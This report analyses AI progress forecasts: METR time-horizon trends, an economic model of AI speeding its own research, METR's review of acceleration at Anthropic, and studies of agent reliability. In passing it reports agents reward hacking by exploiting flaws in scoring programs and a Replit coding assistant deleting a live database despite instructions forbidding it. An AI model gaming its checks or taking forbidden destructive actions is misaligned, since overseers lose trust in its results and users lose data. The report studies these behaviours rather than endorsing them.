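| 8.5 hours | 7.9 | 23 months (April 2028) | 32 months (January 2029) | 55 months (December 2030) |
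| 4 hours, at 80% success | 9.0 | 26 months (July 2028) | 36 months (May 2029) | 63 months (August 2031) |

Only one of the twelve dates falls after 2030. The starting point matters less than people might expect. At the four-month rate, starting from 8.5 hours instead of 55 delays the date by 11 months, whereas moving from the fastest rate to the slowest delays the date in the 16-hour row by 29 months. Someone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to argue that the doubling will slow down or that the tasks are the wrong ones, because finding that today's value is two or three times too high would not be enough.

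Forecasters who relied on the older, slower trend have already underestimated progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be under about 15. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by March Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, more recently estimated 30 to 40 hours for the best available models. If Todd meant the 50% time horizon, his estimate is about what the table's two slower rates would predict for November 2026 (45 hours at four months, 29 at seven). But he inferred it from Anthropic's index, so it is weaker evidence for the trend than a new measurement would be.

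The trend may not continue. METR compared several curves and found that an exponential fits the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. It did not try to fit an S-curve, which levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing and because the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. The data so far would look much the same whether the ceiling was at 100 hours or 100,000.

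### Exhausted benchmarks and open mathematical problems

Models have improved at a similar speed on other tests. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real faults in open-source software, the top score rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year, according to TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (January 2025). In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report that during 2025 the leading score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25% by October. Over the same months, the best models went from about 10% to about 25% on FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days. They add that most of these gains did not need larger training runs, and take this as a sign that developers have more improvements to find.

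Even on FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, AI models came close to a perfect score within little more than a year. The Chinese outlet QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best score rose from about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025 to 97.6%, achieved by GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because Epoch had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, but a correction of that size couldn't explain most of the gain.

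Open problems are a stronger test than benchmarks because nobody knows the answers, so no model can have seen them in training. The most striking examples are the two Millennium Prize results that Williams reports. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez mentions another problem, which AI helped to settle after mathematicians had failed to solve it for 87 years.

How much to trust such a result depends on how people have checked it. When a mathematician or a model writes a proof in a formal language, a program can verify every step, and the main remaining doubt is whether the formal statement matches the original problem. Specialists have to read a proof written in ordinary prose, which can take months or years for a famous problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute awards a Millennium prize only if at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians generally accept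 the solution. Neither of Williams's two results could have met that standard by November 2026. An error could still invalidate one of them, but errors are much less likely to account for the whole run of results. It is harder to judge how much of the credit belongs to AI when a person worked with the model, as in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Does the trend carry over to other work?

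METR's tests include few of the long tasks that matter most for the argument. In the January set, only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, it fails too few to establish the upper end of its curve. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes David Rein of METR describing the measurements for recent models as "extremely noisy", and concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact. METR's November update includes longer tasks to try to fix this problem.

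The result also depends on how METR counts cheating. Agents sometimes earn a passing score without doing the task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. METR's reviewers look for these attempts and rescore them. If they rejected one success in five, an agent's success rate on tasks near its time horizon would fall from 50% to 40%. On a curve as flat as the one for Opus 4.5, that would halve the time horizon. It isn't obvious whether these attempts should count as successes or failures. A model that cheated has not shown that it can do the task, but it might have done it honestly without the shortcut.

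Critics also object to METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin thinks the sample of people behind them was far too small and biased. METR says its times are probably too long, because its contractors come to each task without the background an employee would have. This alone does little to change the forecast. If every human time were ten times too long, the time horizons would need another 3.3 doublings to compensate, or about 13 months at the four-month rate.

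The choice of success rate matters more. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of large language models, argues that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that a chart built on it does not address reliability at all. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he says he would like to see data at 95% or 99%. METR replies that a 99% time horizon would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that the 50% and 80% trends have been so similar that it expects the same at higher rates. But The Decoder pointed out that when Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, its 80% time horizon was about the same as those of older models.

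The most damaging objection to the extrapolation may be that METR tests AI on the kind of work at which training is most effective. METR needs tasks that a program can score. Companies need the same kind of task to train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. Witkin also quotes METR's original paper on how its tasks differ from real work. For example, they involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic test.

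The November update has the most direct evidence on this point. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, a job its own staff do, and METR researchers who scored the designs found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised, and he welcomed the move to more creative tests. These are only two tasks, and a design that is close to useful can still get no credit, so the result is weak evidence of how far behind the models are.

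Another recent METR measure compares AI and people by cost. An agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget above which people get more improvement than the agent for the same money. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which human contributors put in roughly $2,500 worth of working time for each 1% gain in speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The human cost is very uncertain, and the agents started from a program that people had already improved about 77 times, so the easy gains were gone. But a program can score the speedrun, so difficulty in checking the answer can't explain why the agents did poorly. They seem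 to have lacked good ideas, since the contest's maintainer thought most of their suggestions were usable but many were unoriginal.

Data from inside AI companies also point to a gap. Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes, although OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that their success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October 2026.

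Those who expect the trend to carry over reply that models have repeatedly passed limits that people announced. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, recalls that until about ten years earlier it was easy to name simple things AI couldn't do, such as recognising objects in pictures or transcribing speech. Since then, claims that AI can't do something have often soon proved false, and researchers have struggled to build benchmarks that stay difficult for it. He doubts that this is purely an artefact of measurement, because practical and commercial uses of AI were growing quickly at the same time.

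This is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that AI will never do a particular task. It is weaker evidence about when AI will do it, since most of the limits on Karnofsky's list were also benchmarks with answers that a program could check. METR has also measured time horizons in several domains besides software. It found similar exponential trends at very different levels, and it expects the time horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the time horizon for work that needs judgement is a thousand times shorter than for software but grows at the same rate, it is ten doublings behind, or a little over three years if it doubles every four months. If it grows more slowly, the gap will widen every year, and the time horizon for software could reach 2,000 hours while AI still can't do much of the economy's work alone.

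## Whether AI can speed up its own development

If time horizons keep doubling every four months, progress will be fast but steady. *AI 2027* predicts that the doubling time will shrink, because each new model will do more of the research behind the next one. Society could then face superintelligence within a year of getting AI that programs well. But if research gets harder faster than models get better at it, AI companies' progress will speed up for a while and then slow down.

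### The loop in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* measures how much AI speeds up AI research with a number it calls the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional company, improves its algorithms as much in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish, so AI that writes code ten times faster raises it by much less than a factor of ten. It excludes gains from buying more chips. *AI 2027* attributes about half of recent AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power.

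The loop then has three stages:

1. *Automated coding.* In early 2026, OpenBrain's models do much of its routine programming, and the multiplier is 1.5. By January 2027 it is 3. In March, OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", which does any programming task in AI research as well as the company's best engineer and much faster. It runs 200,000 copies, but the multiplier only reaches 4, because programming is only part of research.
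2. *Automated research.* By September 2027, a new model is also better than any person at the rest of the job, such as deciding which experiments to run and working out what the results mean. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, and the multiplier reaches about 50. The company now gets a year's worth of algorithmic progress in a week.
3. *Superintelligence.* At that pace, OpenBrain needs only a few more months to build it, and does so by the end of 2027.

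Most of the acceleration comes between March and September, when the multiplier rises from 4 to 50. That step depends on what AI researchers call *research taste*, the ability to guess which experiments are worth the time and chips. A program can check whether code works, but it can't easily check whether an idea was worth trying, and METR has found models weaker at this kind of judgement than at coding. Companies could therefore automate nearly all their programming and stay at the first stage for years.

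Even if AI masters research, a vast amount of research labour may not produce vast progress. Economists have a simple model of how research labour turns into progress.

### A model of the loop

The model describes how fast AI software improves:

g = R^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the quality of the software, g is the rate at which A grows, and R is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra effort raises the growth rate. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) determines how much harder further improvements become as the software gets better, since researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

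As long as people do the research, better software doesn't create more researchers. If R stayed the same, g would fall as A rose. AI companies have avoided this by hiring more people and buying more chips every year. When R grows at a steady rate n, g settles at λn/β, the rate at which the extra effort makes up for the extra difficulty. Capability can therefore improve smoothly despite steeply diminishing returns, if someone keeps paying for more inputs.

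Full automation changes this, because better software lets the same chips do the work of more or better researchers. If R grows in proportion to A, the formula becomes g = A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates when λ is greater than β and slows when λ is smaller. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, which is about 0.87 times if λ − β is 0.2 and about 1.15 times if it is −0.2.

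The table shows how much this matters over ten doublings, which would make the software about a thousand times better. It assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| λ − β | Length of the fifth doubling | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| −0.2 | 10.4 months | 20.9 months | 10.1 years |

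If λ − β stays at 0.2, the formula gives infinitely good software after about 3.9 years. Real software can't become infinitely good, so the formula must stop applying at some point, for instance when the software is close to the best that the hardware allows. The important quantity is the number of doublings before that point.

Nobody knows λ and β for AI to within 0.2. In principle, researchers can estimate the ratio of λ to β from history by counting how many times quality doubled for each doubling of research effort. If it doubled more than once, λ is greater than β. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. People often and rightly cite this as proof of diminishing returns. But an 18-fold increase is only about four doublings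 of effort, and chip density doubled about 20 times over the same decades. By this measure, λ was well above β for chips, so an accelerating loop is possible even when ideas get much harder to find.

Quality and effort are harder to measure for AI software. Companies keep much of the data secret, and they have increased staff and computing power together, so it is hard to tell what each contributed.

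The model also separates a speed-up in AI progress from a speed-up that sustains itself, two things people easily confuse. AI that makes researchers more productive raises R, so progress speeds up. Whether the speed-up then sustains itself depends on λ and β. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham that METR published in July 2026, introduces a paper on whether the feedback could be strong enough for this to happen.

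### Limits on computing power and data

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and better software doesn't produce more chips. We can account for this by splitting research effort R into labour L and computing power for experiments C, so that R = L^α · C^(1−α), where α (alpha) is the share of labour. If labour grows in proportion to A while computing power stays fixed, R grows only as A^α, and progress accelerates only if αλ is greater than β.

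Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6. Without a limit on computing power, λ − β is 0.2, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If labour and computing power count equally, αλ falls to 0.4, αλ − β is −0.2, and the doublings take longer and longer. In the table above, the tenth doubling then comes in the eleventh year instead of the third.

In this formula, extra labour can still partly make up for missing chips. If it can't, the outlook for the loop is worse, because a million AI researchers would have to wait for the same machines. The AI researchers also run on chips that the company could otherwise use for experiments.

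*AI 2027* accepts that computing power is a serious constraint, which is why its 300,000 researchers thinking at 50 times human speed give a multiplier of only 50. But more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and better researchers choose more informative experiments and stop the hopeless ones early. If these savings kept pace with A, the amount of experimenting would grow with A, and the original condition would apply again. The savings may be smaller for the ideas that matter most, because some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, and a large training run can take months no matter who designed it.

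Progress would continue despite a shortage of chips, because companies keep buying more of them. Its pace would depend on factories, power stations and investors, roughly as it has for the past decade.

Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits come from a different scarce input, real-world experience, which companies can gather only slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They also doubt that more research means more progress. In their 2025 essay, they note that the number of AI papers has been doubling in under two years, yet researchers have tended to crowd around a few popular ideas and neglect the rest, as they neglected neural networks for decades. Hundreds of thousands of copies of one model might crowd around the same ideas even more, which would mean a low λ in the economists' model.

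The AI Futures Project replies that such limits apply to today's methods and that automated researchers would find better ones. It is clearly possible to learn from far less experience than self-driving cars have needed, since a person learns to drive in perhaps fifty hours. But no learning method can supply facts that nobody has collected, such as how a new drug affects people over ten years.

The loop doesn't need most of those facts, at least at first, because AI research takes place largely on computers and its results often come back within hours or days. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about medicine, law and driving, and the loop could still run inside AI companies. The resulting AI might be extraordinary at programming and mathematics but much less advanced at work that depends on long experience of people and places.

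### What METR found inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that the loop may have started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff studied Anthropic's own data from 12 August to 29 October. They wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

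Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. According to Zvi, the data METR received included benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing power used in training, headcount, records of code changes, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

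METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which showed a 1.9-fold increase in the pace of model improvement since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering all the evidence they saw, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. These estimates apply to *well-specified tasks*, where it is clear what counts as success.

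The 1.9 figure depends on how METR calculates it. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR says this drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

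The estimate also relies on models the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had already reported an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher, Infobae explains, because it includes newer models. A handful of recent scores can change such an estimate substantially.

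#### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this guess very uncertain. AI's share has grown over time, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

We can use these figures to compare Anthropic with OpenBrain. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one, so AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. This includes progress from larger training runs, which the multiplier in *AI 2027* leaves out. If half of past progress came from algorithms, as *AI 2027* assumes, and all the acceleration is in that half, then algorithms are improving at three times the old rate with AI and would improve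 at 1.4 times the old rate without it. The comparable multiplier is therefore about 2.1.

The scenario's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so a steady rise would put OpenBrain at about 2.5 in October 2026. By this estimate, Anthropic is a few months behind the scenario, but Zvi thinks METR's finding puts reality several months ahead of it. The estimate is rough because, even if the 80% figure is exactly right, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace gives multipliers from about 1.4 to 2.8. Anthropic would be more than half a year behind OpenBrain at the low end and a month or two ahead at the high end.

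METR also gives reasons why its estimate of the acceleration may be wrong. The true figure could be higher because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models have become. It could be lower because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

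#### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR was allowed to disclose the removals, and acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

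Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that it made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

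An earlier report shows why readers might want more than Anthropic's summary. In the public version, from August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with what METR disclosed about the private version. There, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. The public statement was literally true but left most readers with the wrong impression. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

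METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

METR had some ties to the company it was assessing. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also pointed out that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. But METR staff had not expected to find a large acceleration, because they thought diminishing returns would limit it unless inputs other than training compute grew remarkably fast. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. They are more credible because they changed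 their minds against their own forecasts.

### How much research AI can do alone

OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 50 only when AI takes over the research, whereas AI at Anthropic mostly helps people do their own research. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers told METR of "signs of life" that this might come soon.

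Anthropic's staff describe a far larger effect than the index shows. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. If research effort had grown 12-fold while progress only doubled, λ would be about 0.28, even before allowing for harder problems. Either the staff greatly overestimate their gains, or most of what they now produce adds little to the models.

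A survey of 349 technical workers, listed in METR's *Featured Research*, found median self-reported gains from AI of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, and METR suspects that these are too high. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cites an earlier METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. METR (2026) found that this experiment has become difficult to repeat because many developers don't want to work without AI and refuse to take part. Those who refuse may well be the ones AI helps most, so the measured benefit is probably too small.

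Todd also describes a survey of 18 Anthropic researchers about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four others gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. None of the 18 had thought this possible for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out a few months earlier. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* reports that Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. The models are clearly improving at this work, but a company's own test can't show how close they are to running a research programme.

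AI has done worse in independent tests of complete research projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly. Two projects is a very small sample, and researchers may be hard to please about their own subject. Still, the agents succeeded at programming and failed at research, as the first two stages of *AI 2027* would lead us to expect.

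METR's expenditure horizon is consistent with this, since people were more cost-effective than the agents on the NanoGPT speedrun except at small budgets. A company in that position has good reason to give its researchers AI assistants but little reason to replace them. R would then grow more slowly than A, and the loop would be weaker than the full-automation model implies.

These tests used models from the middle of 2026, and Anthropic has since trained better ones that outsiders can't test. If autonomous research develops as quickly as coding did, the results could be out of date within a year. Todd projects from Anthropic's internal automation figures that AI will lead most of the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both timelines assume that AI's research judgement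 will improve as steadily as its performance on the tasks companies have automated so far.

METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, chips or data would stop progress in the next twelve months. It has little confidence in this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

We also can't tell from the 1.9-fold rate whether λ is greater than β. The rate compares the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace since, and a single large increase in research effort would produce the same result as the start of a self-sustaining loop. If λ − β is 0.2, the pace doubles only after the software has become 32 times better, so even a real loop could look like steady progress for a year or two. If λ − β is −0.2, the pace would start to fall once AI had taken over the research and companies stopped adding chips. The two cases would be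 easier to tell apart if Anthropic published its index scores each year along with its spending on experiments, which it now keeps private.

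## From test scores to dependable work

The *capability-reliability gap* is the difference between what a model can sometimes do and what it does dependably. Because of this gap, a model can do very well on tests of a job and still be unfit to do the job alone. An AI company can use agents that often fail, because its engineers can run the agents' code and throw away what doesn't work. But a bank that lets an agent issue refunds needs it to get nearly all of them right.

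Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task each time it tries. In five attempts, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 33% chance of succeeding every time. The first number matters more to a mathematician looking for a proof, who needs only one success, while the second matters more to an airline that handles the same kind of request thousands of times a day.

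### How researchers measure reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed their approach from aviation, nuclear power and car-making, where a good average isn't enough. Their team includes Narayanan, so leading proponents of the normal view helped to design the measure. They divide reliability into four parts:

- *Consistency.* Does the agent get the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task?
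- *Robustness.* Does it still succeed when a tool fails, the data arrive in another format or the user words the request differently?
- *Predictability.* Does its stated confidence match how often it is right, and is it more confident about its successes than about its failures?
- *Safety.* How often does it break the rules, for instance by changing a booking without permission, and how serious are the consequences?

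Twelve metrics cover these parts. For example, the metric for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², averaged over all tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that succeeds on all five of its attempts at a task scores 1, one that succeeds on four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds on three scores 0.04. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because the metric measures only how repeatable the agent's results are, and other tests measure its ability.

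Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires browsing the web and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. The models attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail.

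Overall reliability improved only slightly in two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. All the models were inconsistent, and small ones were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most coped well with broken tools, but many did worse after a harmless change of wording. Newer models broke fewer rules and were better at estimating how often they would be right overall. On GAIA, however, they were no better than older models at telling which of their answers were wrong, and some of the latest were worse.

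Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of the work agents do, and that other researchers might reasonably choose other metrics. They also tried only one agent set-up per benchmark, and the newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than GPT-6 Astra. A high success rate guarantees consistency only when it is close to 100%. An agent with a 90% success rate on every task scores only 0.64 for consistent outcomes.

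How reliable an AI agent must be depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that unpredictably fails at one task in ten may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when working unsupervised. Coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because programmers review the code before anyone uses it.

### Long chains of steps

Small error rates matter more when a job has many steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and nobody corrects them. Its chance of getting 100 steps right is then 0.99^100, or about 37%.

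| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The table also shows that cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1%, which looks minor on a test of single steps, lets an agent do jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Real agents can correct some of their mistakes. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and fixes nine out of ten errors does as well as one with an error rate of 0.1%. Programming suits this approach because a failed test is a sign that something is wrong. But agents don't always fix the problems they notice. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that in the two research projects Kirgis and colleagues gave to agents, the agents' reviews of their own papers raised many of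 the faults that the human experts later found. The agents added caveats to their results instead of trying another approach, and both stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

Other mistakes are hard or impossible to undo. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

The errors are also unlikely to be independent. If they were, and every step were equally likely to fail, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time would be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. In METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, it was only about an eleventh. This is probably because some tasks suit the model and others don't, as METR found with GPT-5. Such a model does better on long tasks and worse on short ones than the simple calculation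 implies.

That would help users who could predict which tasks the model will fail at, because they could do those tasks themselves. The GAIA results suggest that users can't rely on the model to identify those tasks.

A single weak step can also make a whole job unreliable. If 99 steps each succeed 99.9% of the time and one succeeds half the time, the whole job succeeds only 45% of the time. Giving that one step to a person who always gets it right doubles the figure to 91%. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey uses this kind of model to argue that employers have a strong incentive to redesign jobs into sequences in which AI does every step well. Today's jobs developed before AI, so an agent's failure at one of them may be a poor guide to how well it would do in a workplace built around it. But reorganising work takes time, which is part of the normal view's case for slow change.

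### What OpenAI and Google found on real work

AI companies have begun to publish how often their agents succeed at tasks that staff give them. In September 2026, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge its agents' success on tasks from its research organisation. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to do them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the rates may not represent everything researchers asked for.

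In November, OpenAI published success rates for agents working by themselves. On tasks of two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* also gives OpenAI's figures of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models.

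Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may have come from researchers giving agents different tasks. This could bias the success rate in either direction. The rate would rise if researchers learned what agents are good at and chose suitable tasks, and fall if they chose more ambitious tasks as the models improved.

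An AI agent that fails more than half the time can still be useful, because checking work can be much quicker than doing it. That is why OpenAI's median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October. Suppose a task takes a person three hours and an agent completes it 46% of the time. Even if the person has to redo every failed attempt from scratch, the agent saves time on average as long as checking takes less than 83 minutes. This assumes that the person catches every mistake, which is easier when a program crashes than when an analysis is plausible but wrong. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers also called some of the agents' output "AI slop" and said it needed close review before anyone built on it.

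Some evidence suggests that the agents are useful in practice. OpenAI reports that several teams held office hours to help researchers with their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. This is more convincing than a survey of people's estimates of their own productivity, because it is based on what researchers did when they had a problem.

Google's evidence is less favourable. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, and concluded that people remained involved even where AI was automating parts of it. A Russian article on the report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), reports that AI writes more than 75% of DeepMind's production code. But staff handed only 11.9% of proposed code changes over completely to an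 agent in September, up from 7.5% in April, and people still had to edit about 88% of changes. Argon solved about half of the tasks in an internal test. The finding on acceleration relied on a survey of just 12 senior managers and specialists, so it can't rule out a modest speed-up.

Some Google employees also doubted that Argon's benchmark scores reflected its ability to program, particularly to build websites and apps, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by iDNES.cz in *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*. Google stood by the model's performance, Schoon (2026) reported in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance*. Anonymous complaints are weak evidence, but they fit with the small share of work that Google's staff delegate completely.

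### Sixteen minutes or nine hours?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used the companies' data to estimate how long a task can be before agents' success rate drops below 80%. He got about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for failures that weren't the agents' fault, such as those caused by ambiguous or impossible tasks or broken tools.

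He then compared these figures with what the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index would predict on METR's scale. The predictions were 33 times as long for OpenAI (about nine hours) and 41 times as long for Google (about six hours). He concluded that charts based on benchmarks badly mislead people about what AI can do at work.

Defenders of the benchmarks can reply that the two measures of task length are based on different kinds of workers. METR times capable professionals who are new to each task, whereas an employee who knows the company's code might finish the same task in a tenth of the time. A 16-minute task inside OpenAI could therefore take two or three hours on METR's scale. Real requests are also vaguer than test questions, and Naam's adjustment may not fully allow for that.

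Naam accepts that expertise could make up to a tenfold difference in timing, but notes that his gaps are larger. If we allow for the full tenfold difference, benchmarks still exaggerate by a factor of 3.3 for OpenAI and 4.1 for Google. At a doubling time of four months, agents would close the remaining gap in seven or eight months. Without any allowance for expertise, they would need about 20 months.

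This only works if performance on real tasks improves as fast as performance on benchmarks. Naam says it improves more slowly, and that OpenAI's agents, measured at an 80% success rate, improved far less between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

As a rough check, we can fit METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two published rates for each month. The length of task at which agents succeed half the time rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a factor of 2.6. Doubling every four months would have given a factor of 3.4, so progress on real work isn't far behind the benchmark trend at this success rate. The length at which agents succeed 80% of the time rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes.

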